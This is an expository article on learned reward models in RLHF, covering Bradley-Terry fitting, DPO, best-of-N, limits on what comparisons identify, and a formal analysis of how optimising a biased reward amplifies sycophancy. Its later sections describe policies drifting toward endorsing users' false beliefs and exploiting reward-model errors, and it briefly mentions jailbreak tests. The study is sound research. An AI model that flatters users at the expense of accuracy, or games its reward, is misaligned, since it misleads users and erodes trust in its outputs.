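# Learned Reward Models in AI Training: Opacity, Policy Drift, Preference Bias and the Cost of Labels

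## How a reward is learned and used in training

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and outputs one number, which serves as the response's score. AI developers use these scores to train language models, the text-generating networks behind chatbots and coding assistants. The language model writes a response, the reward model scores it, and a training algorithm adjusts the language model to make high-scoring kinds of response more likely. This is a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from scores on its own attempts instead of imitating examples as it would in ordinary supervised training. When the reward model is trained on people's judgements, the procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

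The *policy* is the language model in training, treated as a probability distribution over its possible responses to a prompt. A *response* is the whole answer, and its reward is a single number, whether the answer is one word or ten pages of code.

### Why anyone would learn a reward

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) wanted to teach simulated robots and game-playing programs behaviour that people recognise easily but struggle to put into a formula, such as a backflip. These systems practise for hundreds or thousands of hours, and having a person grade all of it would be too expensive. The researchers instead asked people to compare pairs of video clips, each one or two seconds long, then fitted a network to the comparisons and used it to score everything else. People judged less than 1% of what the systems did, and about an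 hour of human time was enough for the backflip.

Having people score every response would be even less practical for today's language models. In the main reinforcement learning stage of *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), Nvidia's report on its model of that name, each update to the policy uses 16 responses to each of 256 prompts, or 4,096 responses in total. The contractors who compared video clips in 2017 took three to five seconds per comparison. At five seconds a response, one person would need almost six hours to score the responses for a single update. Five seconds is also too short to read the longest responses, which could run to 49,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) even at the start of training.

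One reason to ask people for comparisons is that they can reliably tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 8* of a course on RLHF. Comparisons also work when there is no correct answer, as with two poems about a goldfish.

### From comparisons to a single number

Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, described the version of the method that became standard. They worked at OpenAI and started from GPT-3, a language model that had learned only to predict text. First they trained it to imitate answers that contractors had written. The result was their *base policy*, the policy before any optimisation against a reward. Then they went through five steps:

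1. They drew several responses to the same prompt from the policy.
2. Annotators, the people who compare or grade responses, ranked between four and nine of these from best to worst. A ranking of four contains 6 pairwise comparisons, and a ranking of nine contains 36.
3. They took a language model (the *base model* of the reward model), removed the layer that predicts the next word, and put in a layer that outputs one number.
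4. They adjusted this network until its numbers matched the annotators' rankings as closely as possible.
5. They trained the policy to write responses to which the network gives high numbers.

The last step used about 31,000 prompts and no human labels. By then the reward model had taken over from the annotators.

Step 3 replaces only the language model's final layer. A language model converts a text into a long list of internal values, and its final layer converts those into a probability for each possible next word. In the usual implementation, according to Lambert's textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, the replacement layer multiplies each internal value at the end of the response by a learned weight and adds up the results. Accuracy, tone, length and layout can affect the reward only through that sum. The reward model can be much smaller than the policy. Ouyang and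 colleagues used reward models with 6 billion parameters for policies of up to 175 billion, partly to save computation and partly because training larger reward models could be unstable.

Step 4 needs a rule that connects numbers with choices. Most developers use the *Bradley-Terry model*, which dates from 1952. It gives each of two items a hidden strength and assumes that the chance of someone choosing A over B is A's share of their combined strength. If the strength of a response is $e^{r}$, where $r$ is its reward, the rule becomes

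$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \sigma\big(r(A) - r(B)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

The logistic function $\sigma$ maps any number to a probability, and zero to one half. Christiano and colleagues compare the rule to Elo ratings in chess, where the difference between two players' ratings predicts how often the stronger one wins.

For a single comparison, in which an annotator chose response $y_c$ and rejected response $y_r$ to the prompt $x$, the quantity that training tries to make small (the loss) is

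$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big).$$

The reward model's training loss is close to zero when the chosen response scores far above the rejected one. When the rejected response scores higher, the loss grows roughly in proportion to the gap between the two scores.

Suppose 100 annotators compare A with B and 73 of them choose A. Write $\Delta$ for the reward gap $r(A) - r(B)$. The average loss is then $-0.73\log\sigma(\Delta) - 0.27\log\sigma(-\Delta)$, and its slope is $\sigma(\Delta) - 0.73$. So the loss reaches its lowest point where $\sigma(\Delta) = 0.73$, which means

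$$\Delta = \ln\frac{0.73}{0.27} \approx 1.0.$$

With a gap of zero, the average loss would be 0.69. It falls to 0.58 at a gap of 1.0 and rises to 0.86 at 3.0, because a wide gap fits the 27 dissenting votes poorly. The fitted gap therefore reflects how lopsided the vote was. A 90% majority gives a gap of 2.2, and a 99% majority gives 4.6. Real datasets rarely hold a hundred votes on one pair, so the network has to estimate the split from scattered votes on similar pairs.

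The formula depends only on the gap between the two rewards. Rewards of 1 and 0 fit the 73% vote as well as rewards of 101 and 100, and Ouyang and colleagues shifted their scale so that the contractors' own answers averaged zero. The formula also implies that people become almost unanimous once the gap is wide enough, but people misread and misclick at a fairly steady rate whatever the gap. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that each choice was random.

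The reward measures expected preference. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026), which covers reward models among other fast-deciding networks, cautions that it is not necessarily a calibrated probability that an answer is correct. If 73 of 100 annotators prefer a false answer to a true one, a perfectly fitted reward model gives the false answer the higher reward.

### Learning from right and wrong answers

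Where questions do have right answers, a network can learn a reward without any preferences. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, used school arithmetic puzzles. A language model wrote 100 solutions to each training problem. The researchers marked each solution right or wrong by its final answer alone, then trained a network on the marked solutions to predict the probability that a solution is correct. A network of this kind is an *outcome scoring model*; other names for it are "verifier" and "outcome reward model". It needs no pairs, because every solution carries its own label, and the loss is the ordinary one for yes-or-no predictions:

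$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[z\log p + (1-z)\log(1-p)\big],$$

where $p$ is the predicted probability and $z$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

The label depends only on the last line of a solution. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning and still count as correct. One response is to use a *process scoring model*, which scores each step of a solution. It needs a label for every step, and Zhong, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models*, list the expense of those labels among its main drawbacks. From here on, *learned reward* means the score from any of these networks, whether the network learned from preferences or from correctness.

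A network trained to predict what an answer key contains can also score solutions to new problems, whereas the key covers only the training problems. When a developer does have the key, a learned reward is often unnecessary. A short program can compare the policy's final answer with the right one, or run the policy's code against unit tests, which check that software gives the expected output for given inputs. *DCRL* (2026) cites the example of CodeRL, a 2022 system that rewarded generated programs according to whether they passed predefined tests.

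*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning for language models, lists the advantages of a fixed check of this sort: the program returns the same score every time, it costs almost nothing to run, and a developer can reason about what it pushes the policy towards. Fixed checks can still go wrong, since a test suite can miss a bug. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) distinguishes such errors from bias in a reward model trained on preferences. A unit test rewards bad code because somebody specified the test badly, but a reward model's bias towards some kind of response reflects the people who supplied the comparisons, and correcting a line of code will not remove it.

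Fixed checks work for few tasks, however. No program can test whether a condolence letter is kind. Even in mathematics, as *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes, one correct answer can be written in many equivalent ways, and a proof in ordinary prose has no single form to match. *What Broke & Why* advises developers to make a task checkable if they can, but says that this mostly isn't possible for open-ended helpfulness.

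### Training the policy against the reward

Once there is a reward, training looks for a policy that earns a lot of it without moving too far from the base policy. In the notation of Shapira and colleagues, the objective for each prompt $x$ is

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \frac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

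The first term is the average reward of the policy's responses. The second is a penalty based on the *KL divergence*, the average of $\log\big(\pi(y\mid x)/\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\big)$ over responses that the trained policy gives. The divergence is zero if the policy has not changed, and it grows as the policy favours responses that the base policy seldom gave. It does not distinguish good changes from bad ones, so a policy that has become more accurate can have the same KL divergence as one that has become more flattering.

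$\beta$ is the *optimisation strength*. A large $\beta$ makes the penalty light, so training puts more weight on reward. Many papers, including that of Ouyang and colleagues, use the same letter for the weight of the penalty, so a large $\beta$ there means a heavier penalty. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) gives two reasons for having a penalty. It keeps the policy near the kinds of response on which the reward model is accurate, and it stops the policy from collapsing onto a few high-scoring answers.

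This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\, e^{\beta r(x,y)}.$$

Training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward. In the earlier example, if the base policy gives only A and B, equally often, a reward gap of 1.0 with $\beta = 1$ makes the odds of A over B 2.7 to 1. The trained policy then answers A 73% of the time, which matches the share of annotators who chose it. Under stronger optimisation, with $\beta = 5$, the odds are 148 to 1 and the policy answers A more than 99% of the time, so B almost disappears even though more than a quarter of the annotators preferred it. The KL divergence from the base policy rises from 0.11 at $\beta = 1$ to 0.65 at $\beta = 5$.

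A real policy has too many possible responses to compute this directly, so developers approximate it by trial and error. Ouyang and colleagues used an algorithm called proximal policy optimisation (PPO). It samples a response to a random customer prompt, obtains the reward, subtracts a penalty at each token for departing from the base policy, and adjusts the policy's parameters to make responses that score well more likely. Nvidia's Nemotron team used a later, related algorithm, GRPO, which scores several responses to the same prompt relative to one another.

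The method spread because of its results. Annotators preferred responses from the trained model, the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT, to those from GPT-3 of the same size 85% of the time. They even preferred a 1.3-billion-parameter version to the full-sized GPT-3. People who had produced none of the training data preferred InstructGPT at about the same rate, which suggests that the model had not just learned the tastes of the particular annotators whose judgments shaped the reward.

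A developer can also use a reward without changing the policy. In *best-of-N*, the developer draws N responses from the base policy and keeps the one with the highest reward. Cobbe and colleagues used their outcome scoring model this way, with N set at 100. N takes the place of $\beta$ here, and a larger N selects more severely. In the two-response example, best-of-4 returns B only if all four draws are B, which happens one time in sixteen. That figure would be the same if the reward gap were 0.01, because best-of-N uses only the order of the scores. The drawback is that the policy must write N responses for every one that a user sees.

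*Direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which Rafailov and colleagues introduced, goes the other way: it changes the policy and does without the reward model. The trick is to run the exact solution backwards. If a policy is the best one for some reward, then that reward must be

$$r(x,y) = \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)} + c(x),$$

where $c(x)$ depends on the prompt and not on the response. The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so $c(x)$ cancels. Putting what remains into the loss for a single comparison gives

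$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_c\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_c\mid x)} - \frac{1}{\beta}\log\frac{\pi(y_r\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{base}}(y_r\mid x)}\right).$$

Every term is now a probability that the policy or the base policy assigns to a response in the dataset. Training raises the probability of chosen responses relative to rejected ones, without using a separate network to score them or sampling new responses. DPO still relies on the same kind of comparisons and the same assumption about how people choose. If annotators lean towards long answers, it provides no extra protection against that bias compared with ordinary RLHF.

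### Four complaints

Developers in 2026 tend to combine these sources of reward. Nvidia's team trained first on tasks with mostly checkable results, then on software problems scored by tests, and finally with RLHF. *Open Rubric System* (2026) describes the single-number reward model as still the standard choice for RLHF, but the Chinese company DeepSeek has dropped it, according to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the report on its series of models of that name. For tasks that are hard to check, DeepSeek now uses a language model that assesses responses using a rubric, a set of written criteria. Nvidia also uses a language model as the judge, after training it on human preferences. The rewards from these judges are still learned, although the judges can explain their assessments in words.

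The case against learned rewards rests on four factual claims. Each could be false, or true only of some reward models under some kinds of training.

One problem with learned reward models is that a developer can tell little from a score about what in the response earned it. *Support Vector Rubrics* (2026) calls the scores of leading single-number reward models opaque, and *Open Rubric System* objects that they compress many different preferences into one figure. Having a short formula for the loss doesn't solve this, because the formula describes how the network learned without showing what it learned. The objection would be much weaker if people could work out what a reward model responds to by altering responses or examining the network's internal values.

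*Policy drift* is an unintended change in a policy's behaviour caused by optimising the reward. Shapira and colleagues claim that optimisation causes drift towards *sycophancy*, which means agreeing with or flattering users at the expense of accuracy or sound judgement. The KL penalty limits how much a policy can change, but even a small change can introduce unwanted behaviour.

*Preference bias* is a systematic error in the reward that gives a feature, such as length or agreement, more credit than it adds to quality. According to *RewardExplainer* (2026), existing studies have found reward models relying on such superficial features. Preference bias and policy drift can occur separately. A biased reward does little harm if training barely optimises against it, or if the base policy never produces the feature.

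The last complaint is about the human labor that learned rewards require, although Christiano and colleagues proposed them to reduce it. They trained a simulated robot to do a backflip with about an hour of human feedback. Nine years later, DeepSeek explained its switch away from single-number reward models by citing the extensive human annotation they require.

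## Theory: what comparisons leave undetermined

A developer can have a reward model that fits its training comparisons perfectly and still learn little from it about why people preferred the responses they did. Several different rewards often fit the same comparisons, and more comparisons of the same kind would not distinguish between them. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) worked out which rewards remain possible under various kinds of human feedback, assuming unlimited data. They point out that this ambiguity is harmless when every reward that fits leads to the same trained policy.

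### Scores from different prompts

The Bradley-Terry formula uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so adding any amount $f(x)$ that depends only on the prompt doesn't change any predicted preference. For example, $f(x)$ could be 50 for requests for poems and −3 for tax questions. So if a reward model gives a poem 6 and a tax answer 2, people wouldn't necessarily think more highly of the poem.

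This ambiguity is harmless in training. Rafailov and colleagues prove that two rewards differing only by $f(x)$ have the same optimal policy. The extra term multiplies the weight of every response to a prompt by the same factor, which cancels when the weights are normalized into probabilities. But the ambiguity can mislead people who read the scores. For example, a developer who discards every response scoring below 3, whatever the prompt, may discard good tax answers and keep bad poems.

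In *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025) show that comparisons do determine the differences in reward between responses to the same prompt, under two conditions. Every pair must have some chance of appearing in the data, and the people who judge one kind of pair must not differ systematically from those who judge another. Both conditions are hard to meet in practice.

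### One reward for hundreds of words

Even a correct gap between two responses leaves open which words produced it. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the simplest rule for turning a reward into a change in the policy:

$$\nabla J \approx \big(R(x,y)-b(x)\big)\sum_{t}\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t}).$$

Each term in the sum is the change to the policy's parameters that would make one token more likely at its position. Every term has the same multiplier, which is the reward minus a baseline $b(x)$, such as the average reward for that prompt. GRPO, the algorithm that Nvidia used, also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards. Suppose four responses to a prompt earn 2, 1, 1 and 0. Their mean is 1 and their standard deviation is 0.71, so the best response gets a multiplier of about +1.4. If 20 of its 400 tokens form a false sentence, those tokens also get +1.4, and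 training makes the false sentence more likely.

Over many samples such errors can even out. If the false sentence lowers the reward, it will tend to appear in responses that score worse than similar ones without it, and training will on balance make it less likely. So the policy can improve without anyone knowing which words mattered. Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of this "credit assignment" problem, calls the equal split crude but workable for shorter responses. It works less well for longer ones. Solutions to hard competition problems can exceed 30,000 tokens, and a software agent can use 131,000 over some 64 rounds of action, in which one wrong step early on receives the same penalty as dozens of correct ones. PPO is meant to assign credit more accurately by training a second network to predict the eventual reward from the text so far, but Zhang notes that researchers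 dispute how good those predictions are.

It might seem that enough whole-response scores would eventually reveal what each word contributes. They don't. Suppose a response of three sentences earns 3. The sentences could be worth 1, 1 and 1, or 3, 0 and 0, or even −2, 1 and 4. To build an alternative for every response at once, choose any function $\Phi$ of the unfinished text that is zero at the start and at the end, and add to each word's reward

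$$\Phi(\text{text after the word})-\Phi(\text{text before it}).$$

When the words' rewards are added up, each intermediate value of $\Phi$ is added once and subtracted once, so every total stays the same. (This version leaves out discounting, which gives later rewards less weight.) Skalse and colleagues prove that this freedom remains even if a learner sees the exact score of every complete attempt or comparisons between complete attempts. Comparisons between fragments of every length would remove it in theory, but only if annotators' rate of mistakes followed the assumed formula exactly.

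For agents that act in the world, it can be impossible to tell from a log even whether an action helps or hurts. Zhang proves this with a small construction. To illustrate with a search tool, an agent succeeds at every task and searches on half of them, depending on a factor missing from the log. If the tasks with a search would have failed without it, and the others would have succeeded either way, searching raises the success rate by 50 percentage points on average. If the tasks with a search would have succeeded anyway, and a search would have ruined the others, it lowers the rate by the same amount. The log is identical in both cases, and only rerunning tasks with the choice reversed could show which is true.

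One way to avoid the equal split is to examine the reward model itself. In *Direction-Aware Token Credit Assignment with Reward-Model Gradients*, Hu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) calculate how the reward model's score would respond to a slight change in the policy's probabilities at each position. They give more weight to the tokens where GRPO's update should raise the score most, keeping the average weight at one. The method beat plain GRPO on average scores in all four settings, which used two families of language model. However, the weights reflect what this reward model responds to near this response, so if it has a bias towards flattery, a flattering phrase can get a large weight.

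### When better answers are also longer

The most serious ambiguity arises when two features of a response always occur together. Suppose that in every training pair the better answer is one point higher in quality and also 100 words longer, and that annotators choose it 73% of the time. Let the reward be $a \times \text{quality} + b \times \text{length}$, with length in hundreds of words. The gap in every pair is then $a+b$, and any weights that add up to 1 fit the data equally well. They disagree once a new pair breaks the pattern, for instance when the better answer is one point higher in quality but 300 words shorter:

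| Weight on quality | Weight on length | Predicted share choosing the better answer, training pairs | Predicted share choosing the better answer, new pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 73% | 73% |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 73% | 27% |
| 0 | 1 | 73% | 5% |
| 2 | −1 | 73% | 99% |

A test on held-out pairs wouldn't expose the problem if those pairs came from the same source, because all four rewards would score the same. Something other than the preferences has to determine which reward is learned. Penalising the squares of the weights, a common training technique, would select the half-and-half reward, whatever the annotators cared about.

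*Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) reports failures of this kind in simulated robots. In one task, a robot had to bring a spoon to a person's mouth. Nearly all the example runs approached from the front, so moving the spoon further back usually brought it closer to the mouth. The learned reward agreed with 97.6% of held-out preferences, but it rewarded moving the spoon backwards without limit. A robot trained on it carried the spoon towards and even behind the person's head. That robot succeeded 60% of the time, against 99% for one trained on the true reward. In another task, reaching for a target, the success rates were 10% and 83%. The researchers had computed 52,326 preferences from a known formula, so neither careless annotators nor a tiny dataset can explain the result. The experiments used robots rather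 than language models, but the same Bradley-Terry preference formula.

Real features are rarely perfectly correlated. According to Kobalczyk and van der Schaar, two strongly but imperfectly correlated features have effects that can be separated in principle, but doing so takes a great deal of data. It also requires the reward model to have an accurate measure of quality. In a simulation in *Causality as the Statistical Conscience of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), preferences depended only on content, but a hidden factor raised both content and length. The reward model received the exact length and a noisy measure of content. It gave length a weight of about 0.53 when the true weight was zero, because length carried information about content that the noisy measure missed. More data would not correct this error unless the measure of content improved.

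The people who supply the comparisons can create the same confusion. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar imagine a chatbot whose users write their own prompts and then judge the answers. Doctors ask about obscure conditions, get answers full of jargon, and like them. A reward model trained without information about who was asking may then score jargon highly for everyone. Assigning prompts to people at random would break the link between who the users are and what they ask. The researchers also call for targeted interventions, which change one property of a response and collect new judgements.

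### When annotators disagree

The difference between doctors and patients is an example of what Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, call *hidden context*, which is anything that affects people's choices but isn't part of the reward model's input. It includes differences between annotators, a single annotator's mood, and a change of instructions halfway through a dataset. They prove that a Bradley-Terry reward fitted to the pooled choices ranks responses by *Borda count*, the average probability that a response is chosen over an alternative. The term comes from a voting rule that gives a candidate points for every rival a voter ranks lower. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, pairs drawn uniformly at random, and a reward that can take any value for each response.

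Their example is a chatbot that advises students in the United States on applying to college. Most of its users are well off and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. Suppose that in a similar case, 80% of users are well off and 20% are poor, and the chatbot can give three answers. Answer A omits the grant, B explains it, and C only lists links, including one about the grant.

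| Answer | Value to the 80% | Value to the 20% | Average value | Average win rate | Fitted reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: omits the grant | 10 | −100 | −12 | 80% | 2.6 |
| B: explains the grant | 9 | 9 | 9 | 60% | 1.9 |
| C: list of links | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10% | 0 |

A beats each of the others 80% of the time. B always beats C but beats A only 20% of the time, so it wins 60% of the time on average. The fitted reward therefore ranks A first, although A does far more harm than good on average. The data don't show the size of that harm, because a comparison records only which answer somebody prefers. If the poorer students valued A at −1 instead of −100, they would make the same choices and the reward model would be the same. The single score also fits the votes badly, predicting that 67% of users prefer A to B when 80% do.

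The ranking does match average value when people's differences behave like random noise that is independent and equally spread across all responses. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that otherwise no method that learns from comparisons alone is guaranteed to recover it. They don't claim that average value is always the better guide, since it can let whoever holds the most extreme views decide the outcome. Borda count also lets voters gain by lying, a weakness familiar from elections. An annotator who wants A to win could falsely report preferring C to B, which would lower the score of B, A's closest rival.

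The researchers also tested the effect on a real dataset from Anthropic. Annotators had judged half of its pairs for helpfulness and the other half for harmlessness. The researchers used jailbreaks, prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving a harmful answer, and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. The rate was 52% for a model trained on the helpfulness half, 4% for one trained on the harmlessness half, and 25% for one trained on both without information about which standard applied to each pair. To address this, they used a model that outputs a range of possible scores, which is wide when the two standards conflict on a response. Judging responses by the low end of the range cut the rate to 13% in the best version and lowered accuracy on helpfulness from 68% to 66%.

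### Other ways to model a preference

The Bradley-Terry formula is itself an assumption about how people choose. Kim, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models*, argue that people judge an unfinished piece of reasoning by where they expect it to lead and by what else its writer could have done. If a half-written solution has set up the right equation but solved nothing, adding up the rewards earned so far might give it zero, the same as a dead end. They propose to read a preference as a judgement of *regret*, which for each step is

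$$\text{regret}=V^{*}(\text{text so far})-Q^{\mu}(\text{text so far},\text{step}).$$

The regret of a step is $V^{*} - Q^{\mu}$, where $V^{*}$ is the value of continuing as well as possible and $Q^{\mu}$ is the value of taking the step and then continuing as the response's writer would. Scoring steps by regret removes one ambiguity. Many step-level rewards agree on the best policy but differ by a term that depends on the text so far, and that term cancels in the subtraction. Using regret matters less for finished responses. If two complete answers to one prompt each count as a single step, $V^{*}$ is the same for both, so the answer with less regret is the one with more reward.

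On AlpacaEval 2, where a language model compares a policy's answers with reference answers, a 4-billion-parameter policy trained with the regret method won 55% of the time after correction for length. DPO reached 33%, and KTO, which learns from separate labels of good and bad, reached 52%. On Arena-Hard, a harder test of the same sort, KTO scored 64% and the regret method 60%. These results are good evidence for the regret method as a training recipe but little evidence about how people judge, because the preferences used to train the chat policies were synthetic.

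Another proposal replaces the single score with a *general preference model*, which takes two responses together and outputs the probability that people prefer one to the other. Such a model can represent cycles. Suppose a third of annotators rank three answers A > B > C, another third B > C > A, and the rest C > A > B. Two thirds prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. No set of scores can reproduce these majorities, and the best-fitting Bradley-Terry reward scores all three answers equally and predicts an even split for every pair.

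That flexibility makes large errors harder to rule out, as Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) illustrate with a toy calculation in *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*. Annotators compare every pair of $K$ responses equally often. If each response has a single underlying score, a scalar model can pool all $K-1$ comparisons that involve it. A general model has to learn each pair separately, and the guaranteed limit on its worst error is larger by a factor that grows like $\sqrt{K}$. With 100 responses and 95% confidence, their formulas give a limit about six times as large. A policy in training tends to find such errors and exploit them. The researchers call the argument heuristic. It compares upper limits rather than actual errors, and it assumes that the scalar model is right. It also leaves out the information that a neural network would share between pairs.

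There are still good reasons to keep the single score. When human judgements are scarce, a slightly wrong model that pools them may give the policy less misleading rewards than a flexible model that doesn't. And a developer who finds a cycle, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, still has to decide what the chatbot should say.

### From proofs to real datasets

Proofs of this kind show what a type of data leaves undetermined, but not which of the possible rewards a particular network has learned. In a real dataset, some good answers are short and some long ones are bad, and a network built from a language model may already represent quality and length separately. Researchers have to test whether the network treats length as quality, for example by changing an answer's length and scoring it again.

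In other respects, real data are worse than the proofs assume. Skalse and colleagues stress that their results apply to unlimited data from people who choose exactly as the formula says, whereas real datasets are finite and people don't follow the formula. The Borda result also requires pairs drawn uniformly at random, but developers usually compare outputs from their current policies.

Disagreement between models roughly indicates where the data are insufficient. Formenti and colleagues trained five general preference models on separate parts of one dataset, labeled by a language model, and averaged their predictions. The average was wrong on 24% of held-out pairs overall, on 41% of the tenth of pairs where the models disagreed most, and still on 8% of the tenth where they disagreed least. Models can agree and be wrong because they learn the same pattern from their data. If longer answers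 are better in all five parts of a dataset, for example, all five models can learn to reward length.

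## Theory: how optimising a flawed reward shifts behaviour

A small bias in a reward can have a small or large effect on behaviour, depending on how strongly training optimises that reward. Suppose a reward model scores answers slightly higher when they endorse what the user already believes, whether or not it is true. Shapira and colleagues worked out how often a policy trained on this reward will endorse false beliefs, assuming that training finds the best possible policy for the reward.

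### The ideal trained policy

The ideal policy multiplies each response's base probability by $e^{\beta r}$. To see why no other policy does better on a prompt $x$, let $Z(x)$ be the average of $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$ over the base policy's responses, and write the ideal policy as

$$\pi_\beta(y\mid x)=\frac{\pi_{\text{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\beta r(x,y)}}{Z(x)}.$$

Dividing by $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives the expression that DPO uses, with $c(x)=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)$. Now substitute that expression into the training objective for any policy $\pi$. The base policy cancels, which leaves

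$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r]-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{base}})=\frac{1}{\beta}\log Z(x)-\frac{1}{\beta}\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_\beta).$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The KL divergence in the second is never negative and is zero only when $\pi=\pi_\beta$, so $\pi_\beta$ is the only optimal policy.

Statisticians call this reweighting an *exponential tilt*. Physicists call the result the Gibbs distribution, and control theorists used it in the 2000s. According to *Exponential families from a single KL identity* (2026), researchers who train language models largely rediscovered it on their own. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the base policy as a prior belief and the exponential of the reward as the evidence that updates it.

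### When a behaviour becomes more common

Let $g(x,y)$ be 1 if a response shows some behaviour and 0 if it doesn't. Shapira and colleagues prove that training changes the rate of the behaviour by

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi_\beta}[g]-\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[g]=\frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\;e^{\beta r}\big)}{Z(x)}.$$

So a behaviour becomes more common exactly when it is positively correlated with the weight $e^{\beta r}$ among the base policy's responses. This can happen even if the reward model does not respond to the behaviour itself. For example, if flattering answers tend to be better organised than blunt ones, a reward for good organisation can make flattery more common.

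Write $p$ for the base policy's rate of the behaviour, $m_1$ for the average weight of responses that show it, and $m_0$ for the average weight of the others. The new rate is

$$\frac{p\,m_1}{p\,m_1+(1-p)\,m_0}.$$

Suppose the base policy endorses a user's false claim 20% of the time, and endorsement adds one point of reward. Then $m_1/m_0=e^{\beta}$, and the endorsement rate rises to about 40% at $\beta=1$, 65% at $\beta=2$ and 83% at $\beta=3$.

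If the base policy seldom endorses the claim, it takes stronger optimisation to make endorsement common. An endorsement rate that starts at 0.1% rises to only 2% at $\beta=3$, but to 96% at $\beta=10$.

When $\beta$ is small, the change is roughly $\beta\,p(1-p)$ times the difference in average reward between the two groups of answers. As $\beta$ grows, that difference predicts the change poorly, because the exponential gives more weight to the highest scores. Suppose every correcting answer earns 1, while 99% of endorsing answers earn 0 and the other 1% earn 5. Endorsing answers earn only 0.05 on average, and at $\beta=0.5$ training cuts their rate from 20% to 14%. At $\beta=1$ the rate is 19%, and at $\beta=2$ it is 88%, nearly all from the answers that earn 5. A developer who tested only weak optimisation would conclude that this reward discourages sycophancy.

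Best-of-N has a similar theorem. Let $U(y)$ be the share of the base policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. A response wins if the other $N-1$ draws all score no higher, which happens with probability $U(y)^{N-1}$. Ignoring ties, the change in the behaviour's rate is

$$N\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(g,\;U^{N-1}\big).$$

If every endorsing answer outscores every correcting one, best-of-N returns a correction only when all $N$ draws are corrections. The endorsement rate is then $1-0.8^N$, or 59% at $N=4$ and 97% at $N=16$.

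### From annotators to the reward

The extra point for endorsement has to come from somewhere. Shapira and colleagues trace it to *mixed pairs*, in which an annotator compares an endorsing answer $y_1$ with a correcting answer $y_0$. They define the mixed-pair statistic as the average log-odds that the endorsing answer wins:

$$B(x)=\mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln\frac{P(y_1\succ y_0)}{1-P(y_1\succ y_0)}\right].$$

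If the Bradley-Terry model describes the annotators exactly and comparisons are unlimited, $B(x)$ equals the difference in average reward between endorsing and correcting answers. When 73% of annotators choose the endorsing answer in every mixed pair, $B(x)$ is about 1.0, the extra point in the example above. At $\beta=3$, that moderate majority is enough to raise endorsement from 20% to 83%.

It might seem that any majority liking for endorsement would produce a positive gap, but a few crushing defeats can outweigh many narrow wins. Suppose nine in ten endorsing answers beat corrections 60% of the time, and the tenth is so harmful that it wins only once in a thousand comparisons. Endorsing answers win 54% of mixed pairs overall. Yet the average log-odds are

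$$0.9\times 0.41-0.1\times 6.91\approx-0.33,$$

so the reward model gives endorsement a lower average score. Shapira and colleagues prove that this can happen even when endorsing answers win nearly every comparison.

However, this exception applies only to weak optimisation, because it concerns average reward. In the example, training reduces endorsement only while $\beta$ is below about 0.2. At $\beta=1$ the endorsement rate rises to 25%, because the policy can shift from the harmful answers to the mildly popular ones.

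When the Bradley-Terry model doesn't fit, even the sign of $B(x)$ can mislead. Shapira and colleagues constructed a case with four answers in which $B(x)$ is 0.32 but the best-fitting reward puts endorsement 0.07 points *behind* correction on average. They also prove how large $B(x)$ must be to rule this out. If all the true and fitted probabilities for mixed pairs lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$, and they differ by $\varepsilon$ on average, the reward favours endorsement whenever

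$$B(x)>\frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

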